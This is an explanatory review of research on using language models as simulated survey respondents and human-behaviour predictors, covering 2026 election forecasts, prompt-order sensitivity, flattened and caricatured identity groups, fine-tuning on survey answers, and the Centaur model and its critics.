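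Pew isn't neutral either, since it openly holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public, but academics who don't sell surveys agree with its conclusion. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, on a broad set of policy issues. The models did better than random guessing, and larger ones generally did better than smaller ones, but they were still too inaccurate for practical use by marketers or public officials. They relied heavily on party and used other characteristics much less accurately, so they did badly on people who don't fit the usual pattern, such as Black Republicans.

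### Elections the models had not seen

None of these tests show how much the models relied on memorized results. The 2026 midterm elections allowed a test without this problem, because the results did not exist when the simulations ran. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns simulated voters in 14 competitive Senate races and froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day.

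The study started from a table that divides the population into 21 million types of people and gives the size of each. It adjusted the table to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Using probabilities avoids a known problem in which a model asked for a single answer tends to give similar personas the same vote.

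The table compares the forecasts with polling averages from the same day. Both are scored against preliminary returns on the margin between the two main parties. The typical miss is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight.

| Measure | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
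| Average error in favor of Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Both methods leaned too far toward Republicans. The squared typical miss equals the squared average error plus the variance of the errors, so we can separate this lean from the errors that varied between states. Removing the average error leaves √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 for the polls. Measured in squared error, about two-thirds of the simulation's disadvantage came from its stronger lean toward Republicans, and the rest came from errors that varied more between states.

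The adjustment to the 2024 results may have contributed to the lean, since 2024 was a good year for Republicans and 2026 was not. The simulation did worst with the voters whose choices are hardest to predict from party and past votes: young people, independents who don't lean toward either party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These voters are the most likely to make an election's result differ from the last one, so a model that predicts them badly will tend to miss a change in public opinion. The simulation got the direction of most demographic divides right but understated their size.

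This comparison covers only one system and one model in 14 races, and a difference of one correctly called winner means very little. Polls also measure opinion on the day people answer them, so some of the error in both the polls and the simulation could come from voters changing their minds in the last five weeks. But polls still did better, even though Verasight makes a good argument that elections are close to a best case for simulation because party predicts votes so strongly.

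A second midterm simulation erred in the opposite direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) gave its personas invented biographies and memories of important events, and gave some of them recent news. The model then answered in stages based on how psychologists think people respond to survey questions. The simulation put Democrats 18.7 points ahead nationally in the House elections, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

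The richer personas favored Democrats more than personas with only demographic facts did, which moved the estimate in the right direction but well past the polls. Personas that used news favored Democrats more than those that did not, though the uncertainty was large. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that the polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage, so the simulation's error against the actual result may be somewhat smaller than ten points.

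In the two tests, one method leaned toward Republicans and the other toward Democrats in the same election season, which makes it hard to correct for political bias in advance. A researcher could subtract a few points if simulations always leaned left, as some earlier work suggested.

### The same facts in a different order

Part of this instability comes from the wording and layout of the prompt. A prompt might describe a 52-year-old Hispanic woman from Texas who has a college degree and is a Republican, or it might mention her party first and her age last. The two descriptions mean the same thing, but they are different sequences of tokens, and nothing in a language model's training guarantees that it will give the survey answers the same probabilities in both cases.

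Shor and colleagues changed only the order in which the prompt listed a respondent's characteristics, keeping the facts and wording the same. This could change the estimated share of the public holding an opinion by ten percentage points or more. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of the prompt can matter more than the sampling error of an ordinary poll. The margin of error that a simulated survey would normally report doesn't include this effect.

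Shuffling the answer options removes a model's bias toward option A. But in earlier work that Shor and colleagues describe, the answers became close to random after shuffling, which suggests that the option labels had largely determined them.

People are also sensitive to how a survey asks its questions, and pollsters partly address this by randomizing question order. Researchers can likewise randomize the order of the facts in a simulated persona and report how much the results vary. This is easy and worth doing because it shows when an estimate depends heavily on the order. Averaging over many orders gives a more stable estimate, but it could still be wrong.

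### Ratings from written answers

Some of the best results come from consumer research, where companies ask people to rate how likely they are to buy a product. Models asked directly for a number from 1 to 5 tend to produce unrealistic distributions of ratings. In 2025 the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive published a method for avoiding this problem, called semantic similarity rating.

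The model first answers in ordinary words as a simulated shopper, for example that the toothpaste sounds nice but costs too much. A second model converts this text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, from a definite no to a definite yes. The program then measures how similar the shopper's answer is to each statement. If *sᵣ* is the similarity to the statement for rating *r*, the basic formula gives that rating the probability

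*p*(*r*) = (*sᵣ* − *s*<sub>min</sub>) / Σ (*sⱼ* − *s*<sub>min</sub>)

where *s*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest of the five similarities. Suppose these are 0.50, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60 for the ratings from 1 to 5. Subtracting 0.50 from each and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0%, 9%, 27%, 45% and 18%. One written answer thus produces a spread of ratings, which helps with the lack of variety that affects direct answers.

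The test used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The simulated ratings reached 90% of human test-retest reliability. Their distributions were also realistic, with a similarity above 0.85, measured as 1 minus the largest gap between the simulated and human cumulative distributions. This strong result shows that a poor simulation can sometimes result from the answer format rather than from what the model knows about people.

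The result doesn't show that the method predicts sales, because the human data were people's statements about what they would buy, and people often don't buy what they say they will. A simulation that matched those statements perfectly would reproduce this error. The products also came from a single category that consumers have discussed at length online, so the result may not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of product, and is even less likely to carry over to political opinions.

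A more general defense of simulation is that human surveys disagree with one another. The trade site CMOtech UK described a comparison between several online sampling platforms and a synthetic audience sold by Electric Twin. The researchers used the same recruitment targets and weighting, and removed bots and inattentive respondents. Even so, voting intention differed by as much as 20 points between the platforms. On most questions, the synthetic audience's results fell within the range of the human samples.

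The comparison is a useful reminder that a single online survey can be wrong. But the more the human samples differ, the easier it is for a simulation to fall within their range. If they span 20 points, a simulation could be 10 points from the middle and still pass. A more informative test would be whether the synthetic audience came closer than a typical human platform to a known result, such as the outcome of an election.

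### Outside the United States

Most tests use American surveys, which probably overstates how accurate the models are in general, because their training text contains so much about American politics. There is less evidence from other countries, and it is rather mixed. Models predicted individual answers poorly in both the Eurobarometer test by D'Ecclesiis and colleagues and the World Values Survey test by Chen and colleagues.

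Results from Chile are more encouraging. Simulated answers were more than 90% accurate on questions about trust when tested against a national probability survey. The test covered 128 combinations of prompt, model and question. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick did about equally well, and simulated answers matched the survey best for people aged 45 to 59. However, when nearly everybody answers a question the same way, high accuracy means little without a baseline for comparison.

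In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys covering Canada and the United States, with subjects ranging from health and crime to education and technology. The models answered for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than a baseline that gave every group the survey's overall average. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, than for better-off groups.

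## Do simulated groups differ from one another as real groups do?

Simulated groups usually don't differ from one another as real groups do. Members of a simulated group tend to be too similar, and the differences between groups are too large on some questions and too small on others. These errors can seriously reduce accuracy. In Ratto's test, a baseline with no group differences was more accurate than the models' answers for each group.

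A small example separates the errors. Suppose equal numbers of city and rural residents rate a proposal from 0 to 100.

| Sample | City average | Rural average | Standard deviation in each group | Variation that group explains (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60 | 50 | 20 | 6% |
| Flattened, gap exaggerated | 70 | 40 | 5 | 90% |
| Flattened, gap correct | 60 | 50 | 5 | 50% |
| Flattened, gap compressed | 58 | 52 | 5 | 26% |

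All three simulations get the overall average of 55 right, but they flatten the groups: people within each group vary only a quarter as much as they should. Flattening can therefore occur whether the gap between group averages is too large, too small or correct. It also raises η², even when the gap has shrunk, because it removes variation that group membership doesn't explain. A high η² alone therefore doesn't show that a model has exaggerated the gap.

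### Imitations by outsiders

Much of the early evidence on flattening comes from written answers. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. They told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity, such as a Black woman living in America. The questions were about what life is like for a member of the group, the person's views on political issues such as immigration, and whether a message is toxic. Each model gave 100 answers per identity and question.

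All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. One human participant used both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who counts as non-binary.

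The study also had people imitate groups they did not belong to. White participants, for instance, wrote as a Black person would. Wang and colleagues then checked whether a model's answers were closer to those of the group's members or to the outsiders' imitations. For the question about daily life, they compared four models on six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On political questions, the same tendency appeared for non-binary people, people with impaired vision, women and Generation Z, but much less for White people. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The toxicity judgments showed no such effect, since identity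 made little difference to anybody's answers there.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this comes from how groups appear in the training text. Writers rarely state their own race or disability, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. This would also explain the result for White personas, because White Americans rarely mention their own race and other people may be more likely to bring it up.

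Replacing the label with a name partially tests this explanation, since authors' names often appear beside their writing. Names such as Darnell Pierre often brought the simulated answers of Black men and women closer to those of real group members, but a gap remained, and Llama 2's answers for Black men did not improve. Names improved the answers of White personas less. These results support the explanation, but they come from only two names per group.

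Raising the temperature did not fix flattening. GPT-4's wording became as varied as people's only at a temperature of 1.4, where it began to write nonsense, and the meaning of its answers still varied too little. When a researcher only wants a wide range of ideas, such as the possible harms of a new app, a third remedy is to build personas from hobbies, pets and favorite meals. These personas gave at least as much variety as demographic ones, without attributing any of the ideas to a social group.

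### Measuring caricature

A group's simulated answers could be uniform without being caricatures. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed the first systematic way to measure caricature in open-ended simulations. They count a simulation as a caricature if its text is recognizably different from an ordinary person's and exaggerates the persona's distinguishing traits at the expense of the topic.

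The method compares three sets of text from the same model: a persona's comments on a topic, the comments of an unspecified "person" on that topic, and the persona's comments with no topic given. A classifier first tries to tell the persona's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's. If it does no better than chance, the simulation can't be a caricature. Otherwise, the researcher finds the words that distinguish the persona's general comments from the ordinary comments on the topic, and uses their embeddings to define an axis running from topic to persona. If *c* is a text's average similarity to this axis, the exaggeration score is

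(*c*<sub>persona on topic</sub> − *c*<sub>person on topic</sub>) / (*c*<sub>persona, no topic</sub> − *c*<sub>person on topic</sub>)

A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic much as anyone would, and 1 means it writes as it does when given no topic.

Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 15 personas in online forum posts and interviews. Non-binary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were among the most exaggerated in both settings. Asked to post about computers and electronics, a simulated non-binary person wrote mainly about identity, while a simulated person with no specified identity wrote about electronics. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, so asking narrower questions may be an easy way to reduce it.

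The method needs no human answers, so it is easy to use on new topics. But it can't show how real members of the group would have answered, and some of them might also have written about identity. It can miss stereotypes too. Simulated women had low caricature scores even though the model had them praise a new vacuum cleaner for making housework easier.

Some of the same groups stood out when *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) later tested five models. The self-descriptions the models wrote for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas varied less than those for other racial and ethnic groups and contained more marked words (words that set a group's text apart).

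### When differences grow and when they shrink

Chen and colleagues compared simulated survey answers with those of real Americans. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real attitudes to gender roles but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. Flattening accounts for some of this rise, as the example with city and rural residents shows, but the gaps between groups also grew. When Chen and colleagues measured the share of each group at the high end of the answer scale, the difference between the highest and lowest groups was two to four times as large in the simulated answers as in the real ones.

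Because of errors this large, a company looking for the group most favorable to something would have picked the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases on the World Values Survey, a model showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 or less. Larger models were no more reliable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstated the influence of demographics more than the small Llama 3.1 8B did.

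In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès separated flattening from exaggeration more clearly. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. Relative to the total variance of the human answers, the variance explained by the persona was 0.19 for people, 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini. In standard deviations, the differences between personas were about 1.8 times as large for Gemini as for people, and about 1.6 times as large for GPT-5-mini.

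Their figures also imply that the variation not explained by the persona was about 0.27 for Gemini and 0.17 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.81 for people. So both models exaggerated the differences between profiles and lost most of the variety among people who share one. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the persona determines the models' answers far more than it does real people's.

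Models can also produce false differences between groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* changed one demographic fact at a time and found that every fact affected the models' responses, including where human data showed no such effect. This is a particular problem for anyone who uses simulated respondents to check whether another system treats groups fairly.

Other evidence suggests that simulated groups differ from one another less than real groups do. *Beyond the Mean*, which used a survey on COVID-19 misinformation, found that the links between people's characteristics and their answers were weaker in the simulated data than in the real data.

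Ratto found that the same three models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, across health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. On specific questions, the models erased differences in access to services and other lived experiences, while exaggerating differences by education, sex, and race or ethnicity. They rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

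Understating the differences between groups can't by itself make a model less accurate than the survey average. Suppose a group is really *d* points above the average and the model places it *kd* points above. The model's error is |*k* − 1|*d* and the average's error is *d*, so the model is more accurate whenever *k* is between 0 and 2, which includes every case where it understates the difference. Since the models were less accurate than the average, they must have more than doubled some differences, reversed them, or got the overall level wrong. They also failed to reproduce which groups differ most, which suggests that misplaced differences were at least part of the problem.

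Simulations sometimes get the direction of group differences right. In the preregistered test in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, they predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four characteristics tested, but not for ideology. In an earlier pilot, the model correctly predicted the direction of the ideological difference on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance.

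### Why Pew and Verasight found opposite errors

Smith reported that Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups, whereas Verasight's simulation of the 2026 Senate races understated most of them. How each organization obtained its answers could explain part of the discrepancy. Pew drew one answer per simulated respondent, which can turn a common attitude into a nearly unanimous one, as *Necessary for What?* (2026) points out. Verasight used the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate.

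Taking only the most likely answer can exaggerate the difference between two groups or erase it. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would say yes, a simulation that always picks the most likely answer gives 100% and 0%, so a gap of 20 points becomes 100. If the real figures are 80% and 60%, it gives 100% for both groups and the gap disappears. The direction of the error depends on whether the groups' majorities agree, which may be one reason it varies by topic.

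Answer format can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that models overstated the influence of demographics even when the models gave a full distribution of answers. Models' reliance on party probably matters too. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men are Democrats, the rest are Republicans, and a model has every Democrat support a gun law and every Republican oppose it. The model exaggerates the gap between the parties, but its gap between women and men is only 10 points, even if the real one is 20. A study of this model could therefore find exaggerated or compressed differences, depending on which groups it compares.

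Pew and Verasight used different questions, personas, models and methods of collecting answers, so we can't tell from their results how much each factor contributed. But Ratto found both errors with one set of models, so perhaps neither organization made a mistake.

### Why simulated people become too similar

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models for Americans' views on abortion and unauthorized immigrants. The models severely underrepresented minority opinions within groups. One possible reason is that the training text overrepresents people who write a lot and opinions that spread easily. Li and colleagues think another probable but neglected reason is that training rewards accurate guesses.

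They prove that always guessing a group's most common opinion gets the most guesses right, however many options there are, as in the earlier example of a group split 60/40.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't describe how a base model learns. Training on text penalizes the model by −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If 60% of similar texts continue with yes and 40% with no, a model that gives probabilities of 60% and 40% has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that gives yes 99% has an average penalty of 1.85, because its penalty is large whenever the next token is no. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real distribution. Wang and colleagues also attribute flattening to this kind of training, and the same objection applies to their explanation.

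Post-training is a better suspect. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards the model for high-scoring answers and penalizes it for moving away from its starting probabilities. The ideal result of that training is

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where π₀(*y*) is the starting probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimization aims at the same result.

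Suppose the split before post-training is 60% yes and 40% no, and yes has a reward one point higher. With β at 1, the odds of yes rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × *e* ≈ 4.1, and the split becomes about 80/20. With β at 0.1, yes gets more than 99.99%. Equal rewards would leave the split at 60/40, and a one-point lead for no would change it to about 36/64 with β at 1. Post-training therefore makes answers more uniform when the reward favors an answer that was already common, or favors any answer strongly enough.

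The same formula can widen or narrow the gap between groups. Suppose a second group starts at 40% yes and β is still 1. If the reward is one point higher for yes than for no in both groups, they end at about 80% and 64% yes, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. If the reward is instead one point higher for each group's more common answer, they end at about 80% and 20% yes, and the gap grows to 60 points.

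Real training only approximates this ideal, and nobody gives a model a separate reward for each survey answer. Still, Jang and colleagues found that OLMo 2's repeated answers moved further from the target distributions at each stage of post-training, which fits the explanation. Post-training to avoid offensive content can't be the only cause, because one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested was trained on examples with the moralizing responses removed, and its answers were still flat.

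The way models use personas probably also contributes. Suchecki and Florès found that personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. The persona fact closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. When they removed only the most influential fact, the next one became dominant on 13 of 15 questions. Removing the top three roughly halved the variation that the persona explained.

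One paper compares the model to a judge who infers a stranger's opinion from a few clues, using the same rule every time. Running the same prompt repeatedly produced only 12% as much variation as there is among real people with the same profile. Adding more facts to a persona could make its answers more predictable without making them more like a real person's.

### Machine bias

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) offer a rival account of these errors, which they call machine bias. Li and colleagues explain that it challenges the idea that simulations fail mainly by copying the views of particular social groups in the training text. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that the models' answers to World Values Survey questions varied little and that their bias changed from topic to topic. A model might lean toward richer people's views on one question and poorer people's views on the next.

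Some apparent social leanings may be artifacts. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) tested 39 models with standard multiple-choice questions. After adjusting for option order and labels, they found that the models' answers tended toward an even split across the options. How well a model seemed to represent a group then depended on how evenly that group's own answers were spread, regardless of the model's training. The same artifact made one model seem to match Mongolia's answers well.

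Recent evidence supports part of the machine-bias account. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, which would be surprising if the models had all absorbed one social viewpoint. But Boelaert and colleagues also found that simulated groups differed too little from one another. That pattern does not hold in the newer models tested by Chen and colleagues and by Suchecki and Florès, which exaggerated the gaps between groups.

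The size of the errors also seems to depend on the social group more than their direction does. Ratto found larger errors for disadvantaged groups, and Smith found larger errors for Republicans and Black adults. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that scores fell when they asked for a specific group instead of the general population. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political affiliation, 4.5 for income or social standing, 1.5 for age and 1.2 for gender. Researchers can therefore predict, to some extent, which groups a simulation will represent badly, but the direction of the errors is much harder to predict, so a correction that works on one topic may make the answers worse on another.

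## Does training on people's answers make a better simulator?

Training a language model on real survey answers usually brings its predictions closer to people's actual answers, even on questions and for groups that the training data left out. In the main test on American surveys, the error fell by a third or more. But part of the gain comes from learning how survey answers are usually distributed, and trained models still do worse on unfamiliar topics. The main tests also didn't measure whether a trained model can predict a change in opinion.

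### How the training works

Each training example consists of a group, a question, and the percentage of the group that chose each option. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people in the American South and a question about how often women lose jobs or promotions to men who are no better qualified. Training adjusts the model to bring the probabilities it assigns to the options closer to the human percentages. To save computing power, researchers often leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of added parameters.

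The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *pₖ* is the share of people who chose option *k* and *qₖ* is the model's probability for it, the divergence is

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*qₖ*)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose. Suppose 60% of a group says yes and 40% says no, but the model gives 90% and 10%. The divergence is then 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. Training changes each option's score in proportion to *pₖ* − *qₖ*, so it lowers the score for yes and raises the score for no until the model gives 60% and 40%. Another common loss, cross-entropy, is −Σ *pₖ* ln *qₖ*. It has the same effect because it differs from the divergence by an amount that depends only on the human answers.

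Researchers can also train a model on single answers. If these come from individual people, the model still learns the 60/40 split, as a base model does from text. If every example instead gives the group's most common answer, the model learns to ignore the minority answer.

Suh and colleagues compared these options on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. Before this training, its average Wasserstein distance from human answers was 0.173. Training on the most common answer reduced it only to 0.163. Training on 100 single answers per question, in the same proportions as people's answers, reduced it to 0.107. Training directly on the percentage of people who chose each answer reduced it to 0.106 with a hundredth as many examples.

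### New questions, groups and countries

For the main test, Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP. They trained four open base models on 3,229 Pew survey questions and the answers 22 American groups gave, then tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and 133 from the General Social Survey.

| Source of the predictions | Error on Pew questions | Error on General Social Survey |
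|---|---|---|
| Even split across the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Four models, best prompt without training | 0.138–0.173 | 0.160–0.206 |
| Same models after training | 0.094–0.106 | 0.096–0.121 |
| Another sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training cut each model's error by between a third and about two-fifths, but even the best model's error was still around three times what a second human sample's would be. The amount of data probably limits these models more than their size does, since Llama 3 70B did only slightly better than Llama 2 7B on the Pew questions. By extrapolating from smaller training sets, Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B's error down to 0.07.

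The gains carried over well to new groups. SubPOP's training data had no age groups, but for the four age groups tested, training still closed about 45% of the gap between the prompted Llama 2 7B and a second human sample. The figure for groups in the training data was 47%. The improvement was smallest, at 28%, for people whose race the survey recorded as "other". Their backgrounds vary widely, so a model can infer little about them from the label.

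Training helped less on new topics. No training survey was specifically about guns, and training cut the three smaller models' error on Pew's gun survey by only 24% to 30%. It cut their error by 54% to 67% on a survey about trust in science, which is closer to the training surveys on COVID-19 and scientists.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of training on the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on answers to 150 questions from people in 46 countries. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the error on those questions fell from 0.139 to 0.060 in eight African countries that were not in the training data. On new questions in the training countries, it fell less, from 0.130 to 0.073. New questions were also harder for the other Llama model and both Vicuna models, but not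 consistently for the three Qwen models.

Cao and colleagues then replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, which shows how much of the improvement depended on knowing the country. Averaged over all the tests, training had reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's error from 0.136 to 0.067. With random countries, the error was 0.076, so about 87% of the improvement remained. The model had mainly learned how people in general answer such questions. Its predictions also varied less from country to country than real answers do, so someone comparing countries would benefit much less from the training than the overall scores suggest.

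### Learning from individual participants

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained language models on individual answers instead of percentages. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 Americans in 210 experiments. Each example gives a participant's demographics, the material they saw, and their answer to one question.

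Training Qwen2.5-14B on 170 of the experiments cut its error on the other 40 by 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the untrained model did no better than an even split. Asking the untrained model to reason before answering lowered its error to 0.166, and GPT-4o reached 0.161 when the prompt included five examples. Training also lowered accuracy on individual answers from 72.9% to 69.5%, which reflects the conflict between matching a distribution and guessing each person's answer. Training the model instead to prefer a person's real answer over that of someone with different demographics raised accuracy to 74.0% but improved the distributions less.

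The gains were much larger when the model had already seen part of an experiment. Llama 3 8B's error fell by 71% on conditions held out from familiar studies and by 49% on held-out questions. However, the conditions of an experiment often produce similar answers, so a model could do well by repeating what it learned from the other conditions. Kolluri and colleagues compared the result with an even split, which doesn't rule this out.

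### Centaur

The best-known model trained on human behavior is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues first described it in *Centaur* (2024), and *Nature* published the paper as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Its training data, Psych-101, contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues rewrote every experiment as text, including the instructions and each participant's choices in order. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the text before it. The loss counted only the human choices, so the model was not trained to reproduce the instructions.

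Many of the experiments involve repeated decisions, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. For the first test, Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants. They then tried experiments that differed increasingly from the training data. One changed the story in a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, another offered three slot machines instead of the two in similar tasks, and a third tested logical reasoning. The table converts the average loss into the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person made.

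| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments in the first comparison. The logical reasoning result is less impressive than it looks because the questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally has five options, so an even guess would score 20%. Centaur also explained anywhere from just under 10% to more than 90% of the variation in human data, depending on the task, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025).

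In these tests, Centaur could see the person's actual earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also had it complete three tasks using only its own earlier choices, which is harder because mistakes can build up. In one task, some simulated participants planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others mixed the two, much as people do.

### Prediction without understanding?

People have habits that a model can use to predict their choices without knowing what the task is. For example, some people tend to repeat their last choice, and others tend to alternate. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still did much better than the specialized models.

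In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur beat the specialized models on all four when the researchers deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat the specialized models on two. Its predictions got significantly worse in every case, so it was making some use of the missing text.

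In the test with the false order, a good predictor could reasonably predict that participants would continue as before, because they had never received that order and the prompt still showed their real choices. But the result is a serious problem for another use that Binz and colleagues propose, which Musslick (2025) describes as a "participant simulator". A researcher designing a new experiment has no real choices to put in the prompt, and the instructions may be the only difference between one version of the experiment and another.

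Other critics found that Centaur lacks human limits. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and reaction times and found both very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol. Science (2025) reported that it could recall more digits and respond faster than people can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur's original tests were not severe enough to reveal such failures. A simulator without these limits might still predict choices between slot machines, but it could not show how many instructions a person can remember.

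The critics also object that predicting behavior doesn't explain it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether a model that reproduces people's choices must share the mechanisms behind them. Binz and colleagues, who call Centaur a step toward a theory of cognition, answer that a good predictor can help researchers find an explanation. They demonstrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. A reasoning model suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule missed, where people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did. This is a good use of an opaque model,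 but the explanation came from the simple rule that the researchers could read.

### Starting from a base model

Grief-Albert and colleagues, whose base models came closer to the human distribution in free-text interviews, also measured how far apart the models placed six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. In the three base models, the differences between groups were about 70% as large as in the human data, while the post-trained versions exaggerated them to about twice the human size. The base models also better reproduced which groups were close together and which were far apart.

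Whether this holds for the strongest models is unknown, because their developers don't release the base versions.

The choice between a base model and a post-trained one seems to matter less once the model has been trained on survey answers. In Suh and colleagues' test, the chat version of Llama 2 7B started far behind the base version but nearly caught up on the Pew questions (0.109 against 0.106, where lower is better). It stayed behind on the General Social Survey, at 0.148 against 0.121. In Cao and colleagues' test, the post-trained Llama 3 8B started behind its base version and finished slightly ahead.

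### Training on a small pilot

A researcher may have only a small pilot study to train on. *Beyond the Mean*, from June 2026, used data from 1,466 South Koreans who had rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. It used the ratings of 74 people to predict those of the other 1,392 from their demographics, attitudes and news habits. The table scores each method on predicting how well people told true claims from false ones, measured as their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones.

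| Method | Error in the distribution | Correlation with real individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Prompt with five pilot participants, all claims at once | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Trained model that writes its answers | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Trained model with a separate classifier | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Both trained models started from Qwen3-8B and used data from the same 74 people. The better one had an added component that chose directly among the answer options, while the one without it did worse than some of the prompts. These results come from one pilot sample and one training run per model, so the ranking could change in another study.

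The best method also worked unevenly. It scored 0.85 overall for reproducing the links between people's characteristics and their ability to spot false claims, but only 0.40 among conservatives. The estimate for conservatives is very uncertain because it comes from 215 people, but a pilot of 74 with the same makeup as the full sample would include only about a dozen conservatives. *Beyond the Mean* also describes a method by Huang and colleagues (2025) that trains a model on how answers shift between groups and reduces the real data needed by 53% to 69%.

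### Opinions that change

Pollsters most need help with new surveys, but the tests provide little evidence about those. Going by Pew's sequential survey numbers, 12 of the 14 surveys used to test SubPOP came before every survey in the training data, so the models were mostly predicting older opinions from newer ones. The General Social Survey questions came from 2022, in the middle of the training period. Suh and colleagues list changes over time as an open problem, along with predicting the opinions of people who belong to several groups at once, such as young Black conservatives.

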